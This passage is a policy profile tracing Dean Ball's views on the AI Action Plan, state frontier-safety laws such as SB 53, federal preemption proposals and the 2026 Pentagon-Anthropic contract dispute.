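# Dean Ball after the White House: his views on AI risk and regulation since August 2025

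## Why Dean Ball left the White House in August 2025

Dean Woodley Ball is an American writer and researcher on AI policy. In April 2025 he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) as a senior adviser on AI, and he was the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. He left on 11 August 2025 to work at a think tank and write his newsletter, nineteen days after the plan came out. He has worked at OpenAI since July 2026.

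His views get attention largely because he wrote the administration's plan, which makes his criticism hard for officials to dismiss. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) described him as a vocal critic of both the AI industry and the government. In July 2026, Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, called him AI's "supreme village idiot" during a quarrel over Chinese models, as Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reported, though nobody in the administration was talking about him that way in public when he left.

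### From think tanks to OSTP

Ball came to AI fairly late. He took a history degree in 2014 and spent most of the next ten years managing programmes at conservative and free-market institutions, including the Manhattan Institute, the Calvin Coolidge Presidential Foundation and Stanford's Hoover Institution, where his subject was state and local government. In January 2024 he started Hyperdimensional, a newsletter about AI, and he became a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. He first got noticed for opposing SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required large AI developers to run safety tests and made them liable for harms their models caused. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, calls Ball "vehemently opposed" to the bill in *Dean Ball*, but Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who debated it with him, remembers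 him moderating his criticism as the bill changed. When Ball paused the newsletter in April 2025 to enter government, he told readers that he had published 75 essays in 16 months and had more than 7,500 subscribers.

Ball had not applied for a government job. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, an interview with Labenz from August 2025, he recalled publishing a list of policy proposals shortly after Trump's election victory, much the same list he would have published if Kamala Harris had won. People joining the administration contacted him, and he eventually talked to Michael Kratsios, who was about to become OSTP's director. The offer came easily, but the paperwork took months because Congress sets OSTP's small budget and many of its staff formally belong to another agency, university or nonprofit. Ball learned that the job was confirmed on the day that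 became his last at Mercatus, and he started the following Monday.

OSTP has little formal power, since it controls no large budget and cannot give orders to other agencies. Ball explained in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that his influence came from controlling the draft. When two agencies send in conflicting comments, whoever "holds the pen" decides between them, and for most of the process that was Ball.

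### What the AI Action Plan is

An executive order of January 2025 gave the president's advisers 180 days to produce the plan. It came out on 23 July, with parts on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Each part has a dozen or so objectives, and each objective has a few actions for federal agencies to take with their existing legal powers and funds. The plan contains no new statutes and isn't binding. Ball described it to Statecraft as a "should" document with no "shalls", and Trump announced it but did not sign it. The executive orders Trump signed alongside it do bind agencies. The Revolving Door Project names Ball as the primary architect of two of them, one on faster permits for data centres and one on promoting exports of American AI.

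About three quarters of the plan's final text was written by late April, and negotiation took up the remaining time. To limit the number of people commenting on each passage, Ball showed each agency only the parts that concerned it until the very end, which also made leaks less likely. White House staff may not put draft policy into a chatbot, so he described general ideas to one and had it raise objections in the role of, for instance, a veteran career lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission. He says that AI wrote none of the plan.

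Much of the plan aims to reduce constraints on the AI industry. According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), it calls for agencies to repeal rules that slow AI down and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding discretionary AI funding. The funding provision falls well short of federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Trump called for preemption separately in his speech announcing the plan. The plan also includes a research programme on controlling AI systems and on interpretability (working out why a model produces the output it does), some biosecurity measures, and work on testing models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The legal think tank LawAI welcomed the interpretability and testing parts.

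The plan mostly leaves out how the government should oversee frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, or the companies that make them. This gap is odd because Ball had worked on that question before he joined OSTP and has worked on it since. He gave two reasons for it in June 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. One was a "tough Overton window within the admin", meaning that his colleagues would consider only a narrow range of ideas. The other was that he thinks AI governance should mostly come from Congress, and the plan covered only what the executive branch could do by itself.

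The second reason is weaker than the first. Ball said in the same interview that he now wishes the plan had told officials what to do once AI became frightening, and "how not to panic", but advice of that kind needs no statute. On his last day in government, however, he told two law scholars on the *Scaling Laws* podcast that nothing he had deeply cared about and pushed for was missing from the plan (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). Both statements can be true if he expected to lose and so never pushed for a governance section, which would make the plan a poor guide to what he thought about governance at the time.

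### The reasons he gave

Ball explained his reasons in *Know Thyself*, published in Hyperdimensional on the day he left. His primary reason, he wrote, was that he had known he could write the plan but was "far less sure" that he was the best person to oversee its implementation day to day, and he thought a president was owed the best person. His second reason was that he thought he could do more for the plan, and for AI policy in general, from outside. He thought private bodies would have to develop many of the norms and standards anyway, and he wanted to work on them "independently and in the open", as a writer. He and his wife were also expecting their first child.

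He was blunter when he spoke to Frazier and colleagues. He told them that he might do a B-plus job of implementation, and that someone who thinks he can do a B-plus job of catching a football shouldn't play for the Dallas Cowboys. He had been a manager for years and never loved it, and he thought his knowledge of the federal government was intermediate.

The second reason was partly temperament. Ball likes to try out ideas in public, get criticised and change his mind, and a White House staffer who did that would cause a string of incidents and probably lose the job. Before joining, he had written himself a letter about the danger of drifting from "ground truth" towards the internal logic of the institution. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had felt some of that drift, and that he missed outside scrutiny more than he had expected, even while working on the most closely read document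 of his life.

The interviewer at Statecraft was not fully persuaded, because implementation needs people who will chase agencies week after week and OSTP had only 25 or 30 staff. The interviewer asked whether someone like Ball would be useful inside the White House on a subject such as the security of data centres that serve the military and the intelligence agencies. Ball granted that a person there could steer such work. But he said that understanding the internals of a language model was not much help in getting an intelligence agency to act, and that OSTP already had people who knew how the agencies worked. His answer is reasonable as far as it goes, but the plan has no legal force and depends on steady pressure from the White House, and Ball, its author, left before most of that work had started.

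Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that he was not leaving over a policy disagreement or because anyone had "pushed, nudged, or otherwise pressured" him out. He told Labenz that nobody should read his exit as one faction winning against another.

There is little independent evidence on this, but it mostly fits his account. Grace Dille, managing editor of the trade outlet MeriTalk, reported that Kratsios publicly thanked Ball for "tremendous work" and that Ball thanked Kratsios and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, though such thanks are common at departures. Ball's new employer announced his appointment the same day, which at least suggests a planned exit. But MeriTalk noted that Lynne Parker, who had served at the White House under both Trump and Biden, left OSTP that same week, also saying that her part of the mission was complete. The timing is weak evidence that they left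 for the same reason.

Ball's later, less guarded remarks are better evidence. By June 2026 he had broken with the administration over its treatment of the AI company Anthropic, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that he would "totally" have resigned over it had he still been in government. He could easily have raised a grievance from 2025 then, but the red flag he named was from 2026. He did acknowledge that the range of acceptable ideas was narrow. So probably nobody forced him out, but he had also found the job confining in ways he was too tactful to dwell on in his farewell.

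### The Foundation for American Innovation and his other posts

Ball's new employer was the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank where he had briefly been a non-resident fellow before joining OSTP. He returned as a senior fellow to work on AI policy and "novel governance models for emerging technologies" (FAI, *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow*, 2025).

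Ball took on other posts alongside that one. *Biography*, a page on his website, lists a policy fellowship at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private governance of AI, and a visiting fellowship at the Heritage Foundation, the conservative think tank. He also co-taught a colloquium on frontier AI governance at Yale Law School. He advised METR, which tests the capabilities of frontier models, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports outside audits of AI systems. Few people advise AI safety testers while holding a post at Heritage, and the combination partly explains why people in both camps read him.

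Ball's new affiliations raise questions about his independence. In an openly hostile profile, the Revolving Door Project points out that FAI has ties to the technology billionaires Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, that it took part in the AI working group of Project 2025 (the conservative blueprint for Trump's second term), and that Kratsios, whose office Ball had left, used to sit on its board. The group also describes the verification institute as funded by Fathom.

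Ball's connection to Fathom seems to matter most for understanding his policy work. When he recommends that private bodies check AI developers, he is recommending the sort of work that organisations he belongs to or advises exist to promote. The recommendation may still be sincere, since he finished a long essay on private governance of AI just before he entered the White House, and people tend to join groups they already agree with. None of the posts on his list was at an AI company until he went to OpenAI.

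### The plan a year later

In the June 2026 interview, Ball said that the plan, treated as a to-do list, was "probably 30% to 40% done", which he thought pretty good after eleven months. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations, so his estimate comes to about 31 to 41 of them. The estimate is hard to check because, according to Ball, part of the work was going on in classified settings, especially on the military side. He said his figure was for what someone with a clearance would see, but he had been out of government for ten months. The figure also depends on what counts as "done". The Wilson Center includes requests for information and new grant opportunities among the agencies' responses, and an agency can publish a request for information without changing anything.

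He counted energy among the successes. He praised the administration's work on nuclear power, though he conceded that this was not directly in the plan, and he expected the federal energy regulator to announce within days a faster way to connect very large electricity users to the grid. He said that military adoption of AI and the Pentagon's support for start-ups and American manufacturing had both gone better than he had expected.

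His complaint was about senior officials and what he called the spirit of the plan. One of its main aims was to get the rest of the world to use American AI. Then the administration gave what Ball described as 90 minutes' notice before imposing export controls that cut off everyone outside the United States from certain frontier models. Ball took this somewhat personally because, since leaving office, he had travelled abroad as a sort of unofficial diplomat, assuring people, especially Europeans, that the Americans would not switch off the models the next time they got angry.

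Ball said that career civil servants and junior political staff had read the plan and were carrying it out well. Cabinet-level officials don't necessarily read every strategy document, and they react to events. In his view, they had first taken the risks of AI too lightly and then overcorrected with measures that did not address those risks. Reporters Whitford and Dress (2026) also wrote, in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, that the White House's handling of security vulnerabilities had veered from the plan and was adding to market uncertainty. Ball probably could not have prevented this by staying, because OSTP has little formal power over cabinet secretaries.

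He also criticized his own drafting. He thought the plan read like three dozen separate objectives with no common strategy, which he would have tried to fix with two more months. He had also run out of time for detailed studies of where AI could help in hospitals and the veterans' health system. He was still fairly hopeful. He said senior officials were reinventing some of the plan's ideas, including outside evaluations of models and a technically competent CAISI, and he thought policy might look very different within three months.

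## California's SB 53 and federal preemption of state AI laws

Ball wanted Congress to override some state AI laws well before he entered government. In June 2024, while SB 1047 was going through the California legislature, he and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published the article *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*. They argued that Congress should take over the regulation of AI models themselves and leave the states free to regulate particular uses, such as AI in job searches.

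Ball and Rozenshtein's main example was SB 1047, which would have set up a new state regulator and made developers give "reasonable assurance", under oath, that their largest models could not cause $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure or a mass-casualty attack. They asked what "cause" meant, and whether OpenAI would have caused the damage if a Russian speaker used ChatGPT to write a phishing email against an American power plant. They also doubted that California could hire the experts it would need, and they worried about a patchwork of state rules. The problem they called most fundamental was that California's legislature could set the level of risk for the whole country, because most of the AI labs are in the state, even though most Americans have no vote there.

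They also wanted limits on liability. People blame the driver if he hits someone while scrolling on a phone, but blame the car if well-maintained brakes fail. There were no comparable standards for AI models. They proposed that courts start by presuming the user responsible, and that Congress stop states from creating liability rules that went further.

In May 2025 the House passed a much broader measure, a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law regulating AI for ten years. Its supporters cut it to five years, added exceptions and tied it to broadband money. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to strip it from the budget bill, as Charlie Bullock of LawAI recounts in *AI Federalism* (2025). The moratorium included no federal policy to replace the state laws, and Bullock concluded that any successor would need some. Ball was working at OSTP during the vote, and by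 the autumn he was writing that his doubts about the politics of preemption had "only grown".

### What SB 53 requires

Ten days after he left government, Ball published a review of state AI legislation, *What's Up With the States?* (2025), which appears on the site of his employer, the Foundation for American Innovation. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year. Ball thought most of them felt an urge "to do something about AI", and he didn't accuse them of malice. He considered that urge a poor reason to pass a law, and he expected the states to keep producing large numbers of AI bills until Congress stopped them.

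The headline number of bills overstates the problem. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) made this point by quoting Ball, who had said that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation. The Federation counted 219 AI bills that governors signed in 2025.

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It applies to any developer that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, publish the results of their risk assessments, and summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass casualties or comparably large damage, for example from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its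 developer's control.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. Each company writes its own safety commitments and the state can penalise it for breaking them, but the law does not specify how safe a model must be.

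Ball called SB 53 and its New York counterpart, the RAISE Act, "technically sophisticated, reflecting a clear understanding (for the most part)" of what AI developers can do, in a remark quoted by Project Liberty (2025). His praise was surprising because the newsletter also described him as a key figure in the push for a moratorium. It reported that Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and that most industry executives had stayed neutral.

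Ball's more favorable view of SB 53 fits most of what he had said about SB 1047. A developer cannot honestly swear that nobody will ever misuse its model, but it can describe its tests and report its accidents, as SB 53 requires. The law also creates no dedicated AI regulator. But the objection that he and Rozenshtein had called fundamental still applies, because California is setting terms for companies that serve the whole country. Ball could praise the drafting and still think that Congress should set those terms, and three days after Newsom signed the law, he published a bill for Congress.

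### "Be It Enacted"

Ball set out the proposal, with full legislative text, in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* on 2 October 2025. Large AI companies would accept two disclosure duties, and in return the states would stop passing certain kinds of AI law for three years.

Ball's draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, starts from common-law liability, which is responsibility for harm under rules that courts have built up case by case, such as negligence. One of its stated purposes is to "clarify and reinforce the common law", and Ball wanted Congress to recognise that these rules already apply to AI. Internet platforms have long had a federal shield, Section 230, against liability for what their users post. Ball thought AI's lack of such a shield made it profoundly different from almost every earlier digital technology. In his view, people who call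 for new laws on "accountability" therefore already have what they want.

In 2024 Ball had wanted Congress to restrict what states could do about liability, arguing that nobody knew what reasonable care for an AI model looked like. By October 2025 he trusted judges and juries to work that out case by case. He called this a "change of heart" but did not repeat his reasons in the essay. He qualified it by adding that a healthy AI industry might eventually need profound changes to liability law. The change was real but smaller than it sounds, because even in 2024 he and Rozenshtein had rejected blanket immunity for developers.

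The safety disclosure rule would require companies whose annual spending on AI research and development is above a threshold to publish how they test for and reduce frontier risks. Ball thought there was enough evidence that models could help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology to justify "modest policy action". The rule is a form of entity-based regulation because it is triggered by a company's research budget instead of the computing power used for a single model.

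The other disclosure duty would apply to developers whose language models have enough monthly users. They would have to publish a model specification, which states how the model is meant to behave and what limits the developer has given it. An annex would cover how the company identifies children and what it changes for them. Ball credited the AI researcher Nathan Lambert with the idea of using such documents in policy, and he also drew on an executive order against "woke AI" that he had helped write while in government. He thought these documents dealt with what worries families most, such as how a chatbot responds to a child who talks about suicide. Companies would decide how their models handle such cases, and the government would only require them to make those decisions public.

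Ball used two companies to explain why he wanted separate triggers. Character.AI's companion chatbots are widely used, but the company probably doesn't spend enough on research to count as a frontier developer. It would have to publish a model specification, with the annex on children, but not a safety framework. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily on research but intends to release no product until it has built "superintelligence", so it has no users and no public model whose behaviour it could specify. It would have to publish only its approach to frontier risk. A few very large companies would have to do both, which Ball considered a small burden in exchange for three years of relief from state laws.

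Ball's spending trigger would cover Safe Superintelligence, which SB 53 would probably not require to publish a framework, however dangerous the system it was building. The law applies that duty to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which a company with no product is unlikely to have.

The last part is a three-year "learning period" during which states could not enact laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing (setting prices with software and customer data), algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. States would keep the common law and all their general laws on consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and intellectual property. They could still decide how therapists and schools may use AI and what their own agencies may buy. The federal disclosure duties, unlike this ban, would be permanent.

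Ball's summary of the bill leaves it unclear whether SB 53 would have survived. He wrote that no state laws in the four areas "may be enacted" during the learning period, and California had enacted SB 53 three days earlier. But he also listed transparency among the areas that the bill preempts, and SB 53 is at its core a transparency law for developers. His federal disclosure duty openly builds on California's, so it would most likely have replaced SB 53's published frameworks. The whistleblower protections fit none of the four areas and would probably have stayed.

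### Objections to the trade

Bullock had argued that preemption works best where there is a clear consensus on the right rules. Ball conceded in his essay that no such consensus existed for AI, and wrote that supporters of preemption were seeking "the muscle without the lift". But he argued that the technology is too young for new statutes, that this is itself a reason to hold the states back, and that letting them carry on legislating was "a spin of the roulette wheel".

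Bullock argued his side in *AI Federalism*, mostly from history. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it barred state laws on "rates, routes, or services" and left nearly everything else alone, including airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage. By then governments had been regulating air travel for decades. He thinks AI is at about the stage aviation had reached a few years after the invention of the aeroplane, when nobody could have sensibly divided regulation between the federal government and the states. He wants Congress to settle a federal policy first and then preempt only the state laws that cover the same ground.

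By that standard, Ball's bill does fairly well on disclosure, where a federal rule would replace state ones, but worse on pricing and discrimination, where no federal rule specific to AI would replace them. Bullock accepts preemption without a replacement only if Congress has decided that nobody should regulate the area, and Ball was asking Congress to postpone that decision. Even so, Bullock thought the proposal struck "approximately the correct balance" and defined its categories much better than rival proposals did. He declined to say whether the trade was a good one. He considered the mental-health category far too broad and suspected that Ball had meant AI therapy. He also thought three years might be too long, since ChatGPT had not existed three years earlier.

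The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects more harshly to using SB 53 as a federal standard. The law has no systematic way of checking whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also sets no minimum, so a company could announce that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it thinks the risk unimportant, and still comply. The group adds that Congress takes years to update a law that California could amend in one year, and that SB 53 gives nobody emergency powers.

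Nearly all of these criticisms also apply to Ball's bill, because it would make SB 53's approach permanent federal law. His reply on minimum standards was that prescriptive rules for reducing frontier risks would probably cause more problems than they solved. He also relied on the courts, where a published framework could help an injured person show that a developer had been careless by its own standards. However, a lawsuit over a mass-casualty attack could come only after people had been harmed.

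He more or less agrees with the critics about verification. Since late 2024 he had been working on the idea of independent verification organisations, private bodies that check an AI developer's safety practices under public oversight. It's odd that his own summary of the bill mentions no audit requirement. He doesn't explain why, but perhaps he thought that audits were too new to write into federal law, or that he would lose industry support by requiring them.

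### The patchwork, and the laws he liked

Trump backed federal preemption in November 2025, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Republicans in Congress tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order instead. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous.

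Ball wished the effort well but expected little from it. In Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), published on 15 January, he wrote that there were "firm limitations" on what a president could do alone. Opponents of preemption agreed with him on this. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had written in December that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

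Most of the January essay surveys new state bills, and Ball was plainly exasperated by them. A Tennessee bill would have made it a serious felony to train a model that could form an emotional relationship with a user. A New York bill would have required health insurers to hand over the "algorithms" and training data of the AI they used to judge claims, which an insurer using a commercial chatbot does not have. A Florida bill would have required a pop-up every 60 minutes reminding users that the chatbot isn't human. Ball concluded that a true patchwork of state laws was perhaps even likely and that preemption "really must be expansive", because Congress could never deal with all these bills one by one.

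He also wrote that his October proposal would have preempted "almost literally every law" in the survey. That looks like an overstatement. The survey included a Washington State bill to stop schools from using AI to predict misconduct, and in October he had specifically said that states could bar schools from using AI in certain ways. Several other bills regulated insurers, news outlets or people who share images. If the preemption covered only laws aimed at developers, as he had said, it would have left a good part of the patchwork in place.

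His forecast is hard to judge. He was counting bills in the second week of January, and most bills never become law. By mid-2026, 21 states had still not enacted an AI law that year, and Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found that fewer states seemed on track to do so. But even a handful of incompatible laws would be enough to create a patchwork.

On frontier safety, the states did the opposite of what Ball had feared in 2024. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025. The Illinois legislature sent SB 315 to the governor in late June 2026, and he signed it on 6 July. In his June interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ball called the transparency language of the California, New York and Illinois laws "remarkably similar" and said that it was not creating a patchwork. He thought these were the best drafted of the state AI laws and that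 they dealt with urgent problems that nobody could still call fake. He also thought that supporters of preemption were helping their opponents by attacking these laws. He saw the real mess in hundreds of deepfake laws, rules on algorithmic pricing, and laws like the one in Illinois that reserves mental-health services for humans. He compared that last kind to occupational licensing because it protects a profession from competition.

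In 2024, Ball wanted Congress to take regulation of model safety away from the states and leave them to regulate the uses of AI. Two years later, he thought the states were handling model safety rather well and many of the uses badly. He still supported a federal law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* judged that the three states had effectively created a national compliance standard. Ball and Rozenshtein had warned that California might do this by itself, but Ball appears to object less now that he likes the standard.

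The Illinois law also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which SB 53 does not. New York's legislature had passed a similar rule, but it was dropped during negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that private verification had gained more momentum than he would have guessed a year earlier. He pointed to Connecticut and Virginia, which had authorised studies or pilots, and to a pending bill in Ohio that he considered the most robust version so far. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published documents favourable to the idea.

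Ball explained the purpose using the example of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Every model has some, so a government needs to know whether a particular jailbreak is bad enough to matter. He would like an expert private body to probe the model and certify that its developer follows good practice.

The Illinois audits are more modest. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, so the audits address the complaint about verification but not the complaint that the framework can be weak. The audits also haven't started, so nobody yet knows whether auditors will find anything the companies would prefer not to disclose. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

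### Federal preemption in December 2026

Congress has still not preempted state AI laws. The White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a framework it sent to Congress in March 2026. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework on frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it preempted too much.

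In July the two sponsors introduced the frontier-safety part separately as the FRONTIER Act. It goes well beyond Ball's bill and addresses each of the main complaints about SB 53. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers would undergo yearly compliance audits. The very largest would also have to retain a federally licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

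It also uses research spending as a trigger, as Ball had proposed, but adds a revenue test. It defines a large developer as one that spends at least $1 billion on AI development and has more than $50 million in revenue, so a company like Safe Superintelligence could again fall outside the definition if it has no product to sell.

The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Its summary named SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the targets. It would have preserved state rules on how businesses and individuals use AI, and laws protecting minors. This was nearly the opposite of what Ball had recommended a month earlier, because it would have displaced the state laws he thought well made and spared many he thought harmful.

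Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September, although 11 had cleared committee over the summer. On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary that calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. SB 315 might well survive under that rule, but so might much of the variation between states that preemption was supposed to end. The full text has not yet been published, and Democrats take control of the House in January.

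The executive branch has made little more progress toward preemption. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override some state AI laws, such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Broadband Breakfast reported that Colorado had already replaced that law with a milder one in May, before any court ruled on it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reported that the federal government had not challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act in court as of July, but thought the Illinois law might be more vulnerable to a challenge.

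## The government's conflict with Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

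The next quarrel was over a military contract, and it turned Ball into an open opponent of the administration he had worked for.

### From contract dispute to blacklist

Ball gave the background in *Clawed*, an essay he published in Hyperdimensional on 2 March 2026. Under President Biden, Anthropic had agreed to let the Defense Department use Claude for classified work. The contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which find, track and kill targets with no human involved. The Trump administration expanded the deal in July 2025 and kept both restrictions. Ball was at OSTP then, though he says he had no part in it. Until shortly before he wrote the essay, Claude was the only language model the military could use for classified work.

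The department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, later changed its mind. Ball suspects that the change began with Emil Michael, the under secretary who later insulted Ball over Chinese models. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Ball said in an interview for the Hoover Institution that Anthropic agreed to drop many of its other restrictions but not those two. On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept "all lawful uses". Amodei refused on 26 February, and Anthropic offered to help the department move to another supplier without disrupting its operations.

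The talks broke down over surveillance, according to the journalist Ezra Klein, who interviewed Ball for The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (2026). Michael had asked Amodei to delete a clause that stopped the department from using Claude to analyse commercial data collected in bulk. Ball explained that in national security law, "surveillance" means acquiring private information, and data that anyone can buy may not count. The government might therefore be able to buy people's location records and analyse them lawfully. It has mostly not done so because it lacks the millions of analysts it would need, but AI could do their work. A contract for "all lawful uses" could therefore have allowed much of what ordinary people mean by mass surveillance.

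On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that bars a supplier from defence work. Neither cited any legal authority, as the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*. Hegseth also said that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic.

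Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. Hegseth relied on a defence procurement statute known as section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies must challenge the use of each law in a different court, so Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

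The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. TheZvi writes in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that Ball nevertheless warned against saying the government had backed down, because he feared the claim would provoke officials into doing more.

### The Pentagon's case

By Ball's account, officials objected to a private company placing any limits on the military's use of technology, though they said they had no immediate plans for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Administration officials told Klein that a company selling the army a tank doesn't get to say what the army shoots. The department also argued that the restrictions were unnecessary because law and military policy already covered the same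 issues, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*.

Officials also had two practical worries: that Anthropic might withdraw Claude in the middle of an operation, and that cancelling the contract would not by itself end the department's dependence on Claude, because contractors such as Palantir used it too. Ball took both worries seriously, especially since the administration saw Anthropic as a political enemy, a view he thought was probably right.

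The evidence that Anthropic wanted operational control is weak. In one widely repeated story, Michael asked whether Amodei would object to an autonomous system shooting down hypersonic missiles headed for the United States, and Amodei replied that the military would have to call him. Klein and Ball each said people who were in the room had denied the story. They also agreed that Anthropic's terms had a broad exemption for missile defence.

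### "Corporate murder"

In *Clawed*, Ball conceded much of the Pentagon's case. He noted that military contracts contain many restrictions, such as Starlink terms that exclude certain countries or a manufacturer's certification of a fighter jet only for certain conditions. But he distinguished between refusing to certify a jet above some altitude, which is a technical limit, and forbidding the air force to fly it there, which is policy. Anthropic's terms felt to him more like policy, and he thought the military probably shouldn't accept such terms and companies shouldn't ask for them.

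No law forbids contract limits like Anthropic's, and two administrations had signed contracts containing them. Ball thought the department should have cancelled the contract and announced publicly that it would not accept such limits. It could have advised Palantir and other contractors to refuse similar terms from their own suppliers. It could also have added a clause to the defence procurement rules for AI in classified work, with a deadline for subcontractors to waive conflicting terms. If Anthropic still refused to compromise, it would have lost its classified defence business but kept the rest of its business.

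Hegseth's threat went much further. Anthropic rents computing power and buys chips from companies that also do business with the military. Taken literally, a ban on commercial relations would have cut Anthropic off from these suppliers and forced Nvidia, Google and Amazon to sell their stakes in it. This is why Ball wrote that Hegseth had announced "his intention to commit corporate murder". But he thought Hegseth almost certainly lacked the power to do it, and expected the attack to be "only very bloody". He worried more about the message to every other company: "do business on our terms, or we will end your business".

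Ball saw the government's treatment of Anthropic first as an attack on private property. He imagined the military offering to buy everyone's Google search data and threatening to label Google a supply-chain risk if it declined. Google would get paid, but it couldn't set terms or refuse to sell, so it would not really own the data. He didn't expect this to happen, but he saw no difference in principle between it and Anthropic's case.

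Ball developed a less familiar argument, about speech, with Klein. He argued that a developer cannot write a rule for every situation a model will meet, so it has to give the model something like a character and trust its judgement. He compared this to raising his infant son. Choosing that character means choosing a moral philosophy, which he considers a political act and a form of speech. In his view, the government may distrust a model's values for any reason and keep the model out of its systems, but if it tries to destroy the company because of those values, "that is fascism".

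The speech argument depends on the officials' motives, and Ball doubted that they saw the dispute as one about speech. They may have only wanted to win a negotiation. The property argument is stronger because it depends only on the threat and the refusal that prompted it.

Ball also predicted commercial damage. He thought investors would charge AI companies more for capital and foreign governments would hesitate to rely on American models, which would undo the export plans he had worked on in government. He gave no figures for these predictions. Anthropic was releasing its strongest model within about five weeks, but its survival is weak evidence about whether other firms became more wary of selling to the government. Ball also found it absurd that the Pentagon had not put the same label on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

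The essay is also unusually personal. It opens with the death of Ball's father and describes the dispute as a "death rattle of the old republic", a line that Gizmodo's *'Corporate Murder'* quoted. Ball told Klein that the essay would make him many enemies on the right.

### Who should set the limits?

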